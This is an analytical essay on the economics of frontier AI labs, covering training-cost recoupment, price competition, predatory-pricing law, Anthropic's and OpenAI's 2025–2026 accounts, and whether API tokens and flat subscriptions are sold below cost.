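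Much of the research budget isn't tied to any one model, either. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, put most of their R&D compute spending into work other than final training runs, such as experiments. A lab has to keep paying for that work whichever model it is selling.

In his answer to Patel, Amodei accepts that training never stops. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference, and the inference supports $150 billion of revenue. The lab makes $50 billion before its other costs, and can do so every year if the training bill stays level. In general, revenue covers the whole compute bill when the gross margin on inference exceeds training's share of that bill. Here the margin is 67% and the share is 50%.

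This is a better test than the separate accounts because nobody has to decide which research belongs to which model. Neither lab passed it in 2025. Anthropic's gross margin was 40%, and training took about 60% of its compute spending. OpenAI's figures were 33% and 49%. Anthropic has passed it since. Even in the weaker third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure costs, although salaries and other expenses left it with an operating loss.

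A lab also has to order its compute a year or two before it knows how much customers will want. Amodei told Patel that labs make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. A profitable year may therefore mean only that a lab ordered too little compute and had less left for research.

The LessWrong essay argues that the need to keep training new models is a problem for individual labs but not for the industry. If no company could afford the next generation, the current models would stay on sale and eventually earn back their cost. That is reasonable as long as the makers of open-weight models have to slow down too. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that if an open model can match a $10 billion model within six months, the lab may never get its money back.

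On Cheeky Pint, Amodei described two ways the growth in training costs could end. Models may reach the largest size anyone can build, leaving the lab with a big and very profitable business. Or they may stop improving, in which case the lab takes a one-time loss on its last model and returns to its earlier scale. But when each model costs ten times as much as the one before, that loss can be larger than all the earlier profits. If the $10 billion model in Amodei's example brought in only $2 billion, like its predecessor, it would lose $8 billion, far more than the $1.1 billion the two earlier models made combined. A lab's record of profitable models is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be profitable.

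## The case that competition will keep prices near cost

Amodei's examples take a model's revenue as given, but revenue depends on what rivals charge. If several labs sell models that do the same work, each can win customers by cutting its price. A lab that later raised its price to recover its early losses would lose those customers again and never make the money back.

### Two labs with the same product

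The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of competition in 1883. Suppose two labs have equally good models and have each spent $300 million on training. Buyers want 100 million tasks a year, will pay up to $10 for each, and always choose the cheaper lab. A task costs $4 to serve.

If both labs charge $10, each sells 50 million tasks and makes a gross profit of $300 million, which exactly pays for its training. But a lab that cuts its price to $9.90 gets all 100 million tasks and makes $590 million. The other lab now sells nothing, so it does better to charge $9.80, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches $4. Neither lab can then raise its price without losing every customer or cut it without losing money on every task, so neither recovers any of the $300 million it spent on training.

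Labs have already paid to train their current models, so that expense doesn't stop prices from falling. A lab that sells at $5 is better off than one that sells nothing at $10, even if $5 is far too little to pay for the next model.

High fixed costs and low marginal costs make this worse. The table compares the labs with two translation agencies that pay a human for each job. Both kinds of business must charge $10 a task to break even when the firms in each market split it equally.

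| Each of two competitors | Translation agency | AI lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal cost per task | $9 | $4 |
| Fixed cost per year | $50 million | $300 million |
| Average cost at 50 million tasks | $10 | $10 |
| Gain from cutting a $10 price to $9.90 | $40 million | $290 million |
| Price at the end of the price war | $9 | $4 |
| Yearly loss at that price | $50 million | $300 million |

The lab gains about seven times as much as the agency from starting a price war, and loses six times as much if its rival joins in.

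Taken literally, the economic model also implies that nobody should pay to train an AI model that is only as good as one already on sale. Several companies keep doing so, which suggests that either they expect buyers to pay for some difference in their products, or some of them are making an expensive mistake.

### Better models and scarce chips

Now suppose the first lab's model is worth $3 more per task to every buyer. If the second lab charges $4, the first can charge just under $7 and keep all the customers. This is the price ceiling from earlier with a switching cost of zero. The first lab makes almost $300 million, enough to pay for its training, while the second makes nothing. But if the second lab catches up after six months, the first has earned back only half of its training bill. In practice, some buyers care about quality more than others, so the second lab can sell its model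 for routine work to those who don't need the best one, and both labs may make a profit.

A shortage of chips also keeps prices up. If each lab can serve only 40 million tasks, neither can take the other's customers, and both can charge $10. Even if each can serve 80 million, the price war stops well above the $4 cost. A lab whose rival undercuts it can still sell the 20 million tasks that the rival has no room for at $10 each, for a profit of $120 million. Selling 80 million tasks earns less than that once the price falls below $5.50, so one lab would do better to return to $10. Labs that have recently been short of computing capacity may therefore owe part of their margins to the shortage. If so, the data centres now under construction will reduce those margins.

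The labs' behaviour in 2026 partly fits Bertrand's model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI was considering significant price cuts because it expected Anthropic to do the same. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, describes the cuts that followed as tit-for-tat and thinks the labs have little protection from each other, since a programmer can try another model by changing one setting. The 80% cut was to GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that would otherwise have compared badly with DeepSeek's open-weight models on quality for the money. As Patience (2026) points out in *Edition 15*, open-weight models can hold down the labs' prices without taking many of their customers.

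But prices can also fall because costs do. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 was priced lower because it needs less computing. Prices also did not converge, and at the end of September Opus 5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf rates as comparable to OpenAI's largest model. Unless Opus needs only half as many tokens for the same work, its customers were paying extra, either for quality or for the convenience of not switching.

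### Zitron's argument

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, also thinks the labs will never recover their losses. In Bertrand's model, labs can't charge more because competitors would undercut them, whereas Zitron thinks they can't because customers don't find the product worth what it costs to provide. That would be a problem even for a lab with no competitors.

In *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, Zitron says the labs expected cheap plans to make businesses dependent enough to stay when prices rose, and expected tokens to become cheaper to produce. Zitron considers both expectations wrong. Newer reasoning models use far more tokens, which raises the cost of an answer. Zitron also argues that a flat fee can't work when subscribers' use varies so widely. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, is an early example. In early 2023 it cost $10 a month, and Microsoft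 was losing over $20 a month on the average user. In April 2026 Microsoft announced that it would start charging by usage in June.

Zitron also rejects the comparison with Uber, which raised its fares but kept selling rides the same way. He compares AI subscribers who move to token pricing with passengers who used to pay $20 a month for 100 rides and must now buy the fuel at $150 a gallon. The subscribers have to change how they use the service as well as pay more for it.

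By June 2026 many large customers had made that move. Zitron's *AI's Brokenomics* reports that after Anthropic and OpenAI put their enterprise customers on token billing early in the year, Uber used up its annual token budget in one quarter and Meta told employees that it would limit their use. Within three months both labs were reportedly considering price cuts. Zitron takes this as proof that "the majority of users will refuse to pay the actual cost of AI". On this view, a lab that cut its prices and later raised them would meet the same refusal. The labs also face pressure from their suppliers. In *AI Is Getting Way Too Expensive*, Zitron argues that data-centre owners need to charge much more for computing capacity, but that their only two real potential customers cannot pay it.

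Zitron is right that large customers resist high bills, which limits what any lab can charge. But he treats the API price as the "actual cost", when it may include a profit. He also expected price cuts to reduce the labs' revenue, perhaps drastically. But Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, when many of the cuts took effect, according to the CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. That was more than in the whole first half of the year. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many models. The average cost per token in that data fell to 43.3% of its April level while total spending rose, so Vercel's customers must have more than doubled their token use.

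*Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, an article in Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, had also doubted Anthropic's revenue figures. It found the $4.8 billion reported for the first quarter and the $10.9 billion projected for the second hard to reconcile with earlier reports. Anthropic later reported $16.3 billion for the half-year, slightly more than the sum of those two figures.

Anthropic also has fewer past losses to recover than the argument suggests. It had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it had used up only about $10 billion. OpenAI is closer to Zitron's description. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to accounts leaked to him (Zitron 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*).

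A lab with a clear lead in quality isn't selling a commodity, which is the best reply to both Zitron and Bertrand. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that the price of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, so every model soon becomes a commodity. But a lab that keeps releasing better models always has something its rivals can't yet match. Anthropic has behaved like a company in that position. Managers at three software firms cited in Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Hard Cap vs OpenAI’s Soft Touch*, say that Anthropic ends large customers' discounts once they use up the amount they contracted for, so they must renegotiate or pay more.

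But this power has limits. *Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI has used deep discounts to win business from Anthropic, including coding work at the software company Rippling. Staying ahead also costs more with each generation. In the earlier example, a lead worth $3 a task had to last a year to pay for $300 million of training. If the next model costs $1 billion, a year of the same lead would pay for less than a third of it.

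### A model of closed and open suppliers

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a customer that learns from using a product, which Bertrand's buyers do not. The paper's model has two periods and three companies: an incumbent lab, a firm that builds an application on the incumbent's AI model, and a rival lab that enters in the second period.

The incumbent first sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its model. Openness can range from good documentation to downloadable weights. The application firm then decides how much to spend on adapting the model, for example by writing prompts or connecting data. More adaptation makes a better application, which attracts more use and earns the incumbent more in fees. Adapting the model also gives the firm experience that makes the same model cheaper to adapt in the second period, when the firm decides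 whether to stay or switch to the rival.

Openness helps the incumbent at first by making its model cheaper to adapt. But the firm can reuse some of the published tools and information with the rival's model, so openness also makes switching easier. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how much the firm learns that applies only to the incumbent's model.

| Strategy | Model-specific learning | Licence fee | Openness | Second period |
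| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | The firm leaves |
| Defend | Stronger | High | Restricted | The firm stays |
| Dominate | Strongest | Low | Partial, but more than under Defend | The firm stays |

Some invented figures show how the incumbent's best strategy depends on the strength of learning. Under Harvest, the incumbent charges a high fee with full openness, earns $100 million in the first period, and then loses the firm. Under Defend, it restricts openness to keep the firm and earns another $60 million in the second period. When learning is weak, the restrictions needed to prevent switching are so tight that first-period revenue drops to $30 million, and the total of $90 million is less than Harvest earns. When learning is stronger, milder restrictions are enough, so first-period revenue is $70 million and Defend is better, with a total of $130 million.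 When learning is very strong, Defend might earn $80 million and then $60 million, for a total of $140 million. Dominate, which charges a low fee, might earn only $60 million at first but encourage so much use that it earns $90 million in the second period, for a higher total of $150 million.

A low price now therefore makes sense only if customers learn a lot that they can't take elsewhere. If they learn little, the incumbent should charge a high price while it can. In an extension of the economic model, a customer can use some of its experience with the rival's AI model too, which makes the customer harder for the incumbent to keep. Coding tools that let programmers switch AI models by changing one setting probably have this effect.

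Xu and colleagues also find that rules intended to help customers can backfire. If a government requires full openness, an incumbent that was charging a low fee may no longer be able to keep the firm as a customer. It then switches to Harvest and raises its fee, and the firm may adapt the model less than before. A subsidy for the firm's use of the model can lead the incumbent to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

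However, the economic model includes no rival in the first period and keeps the quality of the incumbent's AI model fixed. Today's labs have faced strong rivals from the start and keep improving their models. A low price may therefore mean that a lab is investing in its customers' experience, as under Dominate, or that a competitor has forced the price down.

### Recoupment in court

Courts have had to decide when a low price is meant to harm competitors. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, a small cigarette company, had introduced generic cigarettes at about 30% below the list price of branded ones. Brown & Williamson, a larger competitor, responded with generics and offered wholesalers bigger rebates. Liggett claimed that Brown & Williamson was selling below cost to force Liggett to raise its generic prices,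 which would protect the profits on branded cigarettes. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million and the trial court tripled the award, but the court then ruled for Brown & Williamson.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with that ruling. It accepted that a jury could find Brown & Williamson had priced below cost for 18 months, but saw no reasonable prospect that the company could recoup its losses by later charging more than the competitive price. Because Brown & Williamson had only 11–12% of the cigarette market, price rises would have had to earn the whole industry about $9 for the company to recover $1, with the other $8 going to its competitors.

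A plaintiff claiming predatory pricing must show that prices were below "an appropriate measure" of cost and that the seller had a prospect of recouping its losses with interest. The Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, sets a stricter standard for the second requirement, a "dangerous probability" of recoupment. Recoupment matters because low prices that never lead to high ones are good for customers, even when they hurt competitors.

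Predatory pricing is easier to prove under European law. The European Court of Justice's *AKZO Chemie BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1991) concerned a Dutch chemicals group accused of trying to drive out ECS, a smaller British company. According to the European Commission, AKZO had threatened ECS directly and then offered ECS's customers very low prices on flour additives. The court's rules apply only to dominant companies, but a 50% market share is normally enough to show dominance. A dominant company breaks the law if it tries to eliminate a competitor by pricing below average variable cost. Prices above that but below average total cost, which includes fixed costs, are illegal if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In 1996 the court confirmed that nobody has to prove that the company could recoup its losses.

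If competition will prevent the labs from ever recovering their losses, no predatory pricing claim against them can succeed under American law, but a dominant lab could still lose a European case.

### A $200 plan under both tests

The June test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Zitron describes, found that a subscriber could use up to $8,000 worth of tokens a month on Anthropic's $200 plan and $14,000 on OpenAI's, both at API prices. Those figures alone would not satisfy either court, because the tests compare a price with the seller's costs. SemiAnalysis also modelled the labs' profits, assuming a 75% gross margin at API prices. At that margin, the $8,000 of tokens would cost Anthropic $2,000 to serve, and the plan would cover its variable cost as long as the average subscriber used no more than a tenth of the limit. For OpenAI, the break-even point would be about 6% of the limit.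 A complainant would need the lab's records of what subscribers actually use and what it costs to serve them.

The parties would also argue about which costs are variable. A lab that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them could call most of its inference spending a fixed cost. Its plan would then look profitable on variable cost alone.

| What a complainant must show | United States | European Union |
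| --- | --- | --- |
| Market position | Enough power to raise prices later | Dominance at the time of the low prices |
| Price of the plan | Below an appropriate measure of cost, which the court left open | Below average variable cost, or below average total cost as part of a plan to eliminate a competitor |
| Recoupment | Reasonable prospect or dangerous probability | No proof needed |

In the United States, a predatory-pricing complaint would probably fail because the complainant must show that the accused company could later recoup its losses. To make that possible, the low prices would have to drive out rivals, including Google, which has other sources of income, or lead them to raise their own prices. The U.S. Supreme Court also held that judges can dismiss a case without a trial if new competitors can enter easily, as the makers of open-weight models can, or if the accused company lacks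 the capacity to take over its rivals' customers, as a lab short of chips would.

A complainant would have a better chance in Europe, provided the lab was dominant. If a subscription covers its inference costs but not its share of training, its price lies between average variable and average total cost. The case would then depend on evidence, such as internal messages, that the lab planned to eliminate a competitor. A subscription priced below average variable cost would be harder to defend, because the European Court of Justice reasoned that a dominant company has no reason to charge such prices except to eliminate competitors. The court was ruling on flour additives, and its reasoning fits subscriptions less well, since a lab may also sell below cost to win customers who will pay more later.

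In its August 2025 lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, xAI (2025) alleges that OpenAI controls at least 80% of the market for generative AI chatbots, which would help to show dominance. At an 80% share, OpenAI would recover each $1 it had lost if higher prices brought in only $1.25 across the whole industry. But xAI competes with OpenAI and benefits from a high figure, and a share of chatbot use is weak evidence of dominance in coding agents. The suit is about monopoly and exclusion from the market, not prices below cost.

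In October 2025 customers brought a class action, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), over Microsoft's exclusive cloud agreement with OpenAI. They claim that Microsoft used the agreement to restrict the supply of computing power, which made AI services more expensive, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Hit with Antitrust Lawsuit Over AI Pricing and OpenAI Deal* (2025). In 2026 a subscriber sued Anthropic, alleging that its $100 and $200 plans provided far less usage than advertised, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accused of Misleading Users Over Soaring AI Costs in New Lawsuit* reports.

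Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action against the large AI platforms at this stage, partly because developers usually work with several of them at once.

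## Are tokens and subscriptions sold below cost?

The three views of the labs' strategy differ first on whether prices cover the cost of serving customers. No lab publishes its cost of serving a token, but the available accounts and some outside tests suggest that tokens billed at API prices sell for several times their serving cost, while flat monthly plans are much closer to break-even.

### Anthropic's revenue and its compute bill

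In early 2025, Anthropic took in about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). The figure rose to about 70 cents in the last quarter of that year. Tully reports that it had reached $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and compute costs were $5.6 billion. It fell in the third quarter.

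| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

(Some of these figures come from subtracting one reported total from another or from applying rounded margins, so they are approximate.)

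Anthropic's compute bill includes training, as Lorica points out, so it sets an upper limit on what the company spends on inference. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was spending over $1.40 on compute for each dollar of revenue, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of that went to serving customers, so the limit was too high to be useful. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent 58 cents. Even if all of that had gone to serving customers, Anthropic would have had 42 cents of each dollar left. Other costs that rise with use, such as payment fees, would have to be very large to use up the remaining 42 cents.

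Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is only weak evidence against this. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the two main reasons for the loss from the company's amended filing. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the charity charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

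The expensive short-term compute, which made up half of the third quarter's compute bill, is more relevant to pricing. Anthropic's compute costs rose by 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third. If the short-term capacity had cost a third less under a long contract, Anthropic would have saved $1.7 billion and earned $2.07 per dollar of compute, almost the same as in the second quarter.

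Price cuts had a smaller effect. Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that revenue back would raise the third-quarter ratio only from $1.72 to $1.78.

### What "adjusted" leaves out

Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, a margin of 10%. Its adjusted margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. These figures exclude employee shares and non-cash donations, which came to about $2.3 billion in the first half and $3.1 billion in the third quarter.

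Those costs matter to shareholders, but serving another million tokens doesn't increase them. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide to whether tokens sell below cost. It is a fairly strict test because it still counts all the compute used for training.

### The margin on inference

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that tested the labs' $200 plans, estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference is 85%. The estimate comes from the firm's discussion of the filing in October 2026, which 许 describes in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. An 85% margin also appears in the title of Palazzolo's newsletter, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

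The accounts allow a rough check of Anthropic's margin on inference. In the first nine months of 2026, the company had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra. A margin of 85% would mean that it spent about $5.0 billion on inference, leaving nearly three-quarters of the compute bill for training and research. That share is possible but high. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put training at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending, and if that still held, the margin would be 77%. If training took only 40%, the margin would be 66%.

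SemiAnalysis also puts Anthropic's incremental gross margin at nearly 90%, meaning that an extra dollar of revenue adds about 10 cents to the cost of serving customers. This figure overstates the margin on serving one more token when the cost of each token is falling. Suppose a lab sells 100 units at $1 each, and each costs 40 cents to serve. A year later it sells 200 units at the same price, and better software has cut the cost to 30 cents each. Revenue has risen by $100 and serving costs by $20, so the incremental margin is 80%. But serving one more unit still costs 30 cents, a margin of 70%.

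A margin of 77% to 85% means that customers pay, on average, between four and seven times what their tokens cost to serve. This supports Amodei's claim that running a model is profitable and is evidence against Zitron's view that the API price is the "actual cost" of AI. Anthropic could also cut its prices substantially before it sold the average token at a loss, so a price cut alone isn't a sign of subsidy.

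But the average combines customers who pay by the token with subscribers who pay a flat fee. Anthropic could be making a large profit on the first group and losing money on the second.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

The audited accounts leaked to Zitron, which the *Financial Times* verified, cover 2024 and 2025. They break down costs by type and show what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of computing capacity in those years.

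| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | −0.91 | −1.57 | 0.04 |
| Operating loss | −8.78 | −20.92 | |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of what a company sells, which for OpenAI should be mostly inference. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by $5.6 billion, a gross margin of 43%, up from 28% the year before. Some readers of the leaked figures took this margin as proof that inference is profitable and attributed the operating loss to research and development, which alone cost more than OpenAI's revenue.

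OpenAI's accounts suggest that it was probably not losing money on its paying customers as a group. The gross profit would disappear only if more than half of the $10.6 billion recorded as research payments to Microsoft had actually paid for customer inference. The true margin on inference may even be higher than 43%, because the cost of revenue may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, which is not a cost of running chips.

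The cost of free users is less clear. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, more than its entire cost of revenue. Either the estimate is too high or OpenAI counts some inference under another expense. Sales and marketing would be a natural place for it, since free use attracts subscribers, and spending in that category grew fivefold in a year. If all $5.7 billion of sales and marketing spending were inference for free users, counting it as a cost of revenue would eliminate the gross profit. However, only $0.5 billion of that spending went to Microsoft, so the amount spent on inference is probably much smaller unless OpenAI bought the capacity from other suppliers.

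The accounts also don't separate ChatGPT subscriptions from API sales, so they can't show whether any particular plan covers its costs. They are for 2025, before the 2026 price cuts.

OpenAI's 2026 results are known only from press reports. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, *The Information* reported first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about −122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. The loss was smaller relative to revenue than in 2025, when the operating margin was −160%.

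Two other figures for OpenAI's quarterly losses in 2026, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion, are higher than this. They may cover different quarters or measure different kinds of loss. In 2025 OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion but a net loss of $60.4 billion, mainly because of a $41.6 billion change in the value of convertible interests and similar items. The part of that net loss attributed to OpenAI itself, and not to other owners, was $38.5 billion. All three figures can correctly be called OpenAI's loss for that year. Outsiders can't be certain which kind of loss each quarterly figure measures until OpenAI publishes its 2026 accounts, and they could learn much about its prices only from an operating loss.

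### How SemiAnalysis tests a subscription

In June, a SemiAnalysis test put the monthly limits of the $200 plans at $8,000 of usage for Anthropic and $14,000 for OpenAI, at API prices. SemiAnalysis published a new round in October in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026).

Subscribers see what percentage of their five-hour and seven-day limits they have used, but not how many tokens those limits allow. To convert the percentages into tokens, Megalaa and colleagues made repeated calls that used almost entirely one type of token and recorded how far the meter moved. Suppose that a million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 use 2% of the weekly limit (an invented figure). The weekly limit is then 50 million output tokens, which would cost $1,000 at the API price of $20 per million. They did the same for new input and cached tokens, and repeated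 the process for each model and plan.

The results show that a plan has no single list value, because different types of token don't use up the subscriber's allowance in proportion to their API prices. If cached input counts very little toward the allowance, a subscriber whose coding agent rereads the same files all day gets far more out of the plan than one who asks for long essays. Megalaa and colleagues therefore value each plan for a particular model and kind of work, usually that of a coding agent.

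In June, the usage included in OpenAI's plan was worth more at list prices than the usage in the Claude plan. By October, a $200 Claude plan included Opus 5.5 usage worth about five times as much at API prices as the GPT-6.1 Sol usage in a $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). This reversal happened partly because OpenAI halved the usage on its $200 plan.

But the fivefold gap in list value amounts to only about two and a half times as many tokens, because Opus 5.5 cost about twice as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol. A plan's list value also falls whenever the lab cuts its API prices, even if subscribers can use as many tokens as before.

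### When a flat plan breaks even

Megalaa and colleagues call subscriptions "highly subsidized", but what they have measured is a discount from API prices. Whether the lab loses money depends on the cost of serving the tokens and on how much of the limit subscribers use:

break-even use = monthly fee ÷ (serving cost as a share of list price × list value of the limit)

Suppose serving tokens costs the lab half their list price. A $200 plan with a limit of $8,000 in tokens at list price then breaks even when the average subscriber uses 5% of the limit, which is $400 worth of tokens that cost the lab $200 to serve. The table varies both assumptions for the same plan.

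| Serving cost as a share of list price | Break-even use | Monthly result per subscriber at 5% average use | At 10% | At 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 16.7% | $140 | $80 | −$100 |
| 25% | 10% | $100 | $0 | −$300 |
| 50% | 5% | $0 | −$200 | −$800 |
| 100% | 2.5% | −$200 | −$600 | −$1,800 |

The first row uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's margin, and the last assumes that serving costs the full API price. A plan with a limit worth $14,000 at API prices, like OpenAI's in June, is riskier for the lab. The lab breaks even on a subscriber who uses 9.5% of the limit if serving costs 15% of the list price, or 2.9% if it costs half.

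Five per cent of the limit is still a fair amount of work. The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged cost an average of $9.70 at mid-2026 API prices, so $400 buys about 41 sessions a month, or two every working day. A professional programmer could easily exceed that, but someone who subscribes for occasional projects would not.

The average also depends heavily on a few people. Suppose that 90 out of 100 subscribers to a $200 monthly plan use $100 worth of tokens a month and the other ten use $4,000 worth, half the limit. If serving costs half the list price, the lab makes $150 on each of the 90 and loses $1,800 on each of the ten. It loses $45 per subscriber on average, although nine out of ten are profitable. In January 2025, Altman complained that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 plan, which fits this pattern because an expensive plan attracts the people who expect to use it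 most. A lab can often fix such a plan by limiting how much its heaviest users can use, without raising the price for everyone.

### Whether subscriptions as a whole cover their cost

The labs don't publish how much of their limits subscribers use, but SemiAnalysis's rough October estimates put subscriptions at 10% of Anthropic's revenue and potentially over 40% of the compute it uses for inference. If so, subscribers pay about a sixth as much for the same compute as customers who pay by the token. For every $200 in fees, subscribers use tokens that would cost those customers about $1,200.

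Anthropic's accounts show that subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is 21% of revenue, a larger share than SemiAnalysis estimated. SemiAnalysis published its estimate before Anthropic's filing and may also have counted fewer kinds of plan. The table shows how much the difference matters if subscriptions use 40% of inference compute in both cases.

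| Subscriptions' share of revenue | Value of tokens used per $200 in fees | As a share of an $8,000 limit | Subscriptions lose money if serving costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (SemiAnalysis) | $1,200 | 15% | 17% of the API price |
| 21% (Anthropic's accounts) | $500 | 6% | 40% of the API price |

(The calculation treats all subscriptions as if they were $200 plans and ignores the discounts that some API customers get.)

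If training took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in those nine months, as it did in 2025, inference cost about $7.5 billion, of which subscribers accounted for $3.0 billion. Based on the filing's figures, subscribers paid more than twice what it cost to serve them, but based on SemiAnalysis's, they paid $3.3 billion, which barely covers that cost.

Combining the two sources may understate the cost of serving subscribers, because if Anthropic has more of them than SemiAnalysis thought, they probably also use more than 40% of the inference compute. But even at 60%, subscribers would have cost about $4.5 billion to serve, well below the $6.9 billion they paid. Anthropic's subscriptions as a group therefore probably cover the cost of their own inference, although some heavy users and perhaps whole plans do not. Subscriptions contribute much less to the cost of training than API customers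 do.

SemiAnalysis considers subscriptions even more important to OpenAI, because they make up a larger share of its revenue. The leaked accounts are consistent with paying customers as a whole covering the cost of their own inference, but OpenAI also has to pay to serve a very large number of free users.

### The cost of scarce chips

These calculations use the average cost of compute, but when chips are scarce, serving one more heavy subscriber can cost a lab much more than the average. In the third quarter, Anthropic was renting extra capacity at short notice and high prices. Some plans that cover their costs on chips rented under a long contract would lose money on this extra capacity.

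A subscriber may also use capacity that the lab could have sold to someone else. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions reduce Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference capacity by about $36 million. Together with their other figures, this implies that a megawatt earns about $108 million when it serves API customers, who pay by the token, and $18 million when it serves subscribers. Anthropic therefore loses $90 million in revenue for each megawatt it gives to subscribers while API customers are waiting for capacity, but gains $18 million if the chips would otherwise be idle.

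Megalaa and colleagues think subscriptions can still make sense as marketing. They credit OpenAI's generous resets of its usage limits with part of Codex's recent growth. A programmer who gets used to an agent on a $200 plan may later persuade an employer to buy it at API prices, where the margin is much higher. This strategy would be milder than the one in the two-period model, because the lab gives up profit to win a customer but doesn't have to sell below the cost of serving them. The lab would then need the employer to pay the existing API price, which is easier than raising prices.

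## What has happened to prices so far

A given level of AI ability costs far less every year. The list price of the best model, however, fell until 2025 and then rose steeply. Many customers' total bills have also grown because they use many more tokens.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, assuming three input tokens for every output token. By December 2024, Microsoft's much smaller Phi 4 cost $0.12 and scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. These prices come from a 2025 series by Epoch AI, which looked for the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

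Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the decline in prices at very roughly fivefold to tenfold a year. This is more cautious than Epoch AI's older series, which did not count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Small models may also do better on benchmarks than on real work. In one example that does count tokens, solving about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a higher estimate of 13-fold a year.

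*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline, using a different measure. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, estimated the capability of about 500 models from their benchmark scores and compared it with their API prices. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model at each capability level, whereas Zhu measured how the price of a given capability changed across the whole market. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (with a margin of error from 10% to 59%), compared with 92% for a 13-fold fall.

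The estimates differ partly because they use different units. Zhu's 40% is per token, while Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate is per completed task, and a newer model may need fewer tokens for the same task. Zhu also tried to measure prices per task and could not establish that they had fallen. But that test covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so it does not refute Epoch AI's estimate.

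In Zhu's data, the list price of a given model falls by an average of only 7% a year after launch. Nearly all of the overall decline in prices comes from new models that offer more ability for a similar price. The decline also comes in bursts, and Zhu's index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

Customers who are happy with what last year's models could do can therefore pay much less each year, which limits what a lab can charge for an older model. A lab that wants to charge more has to do so with its newest models.

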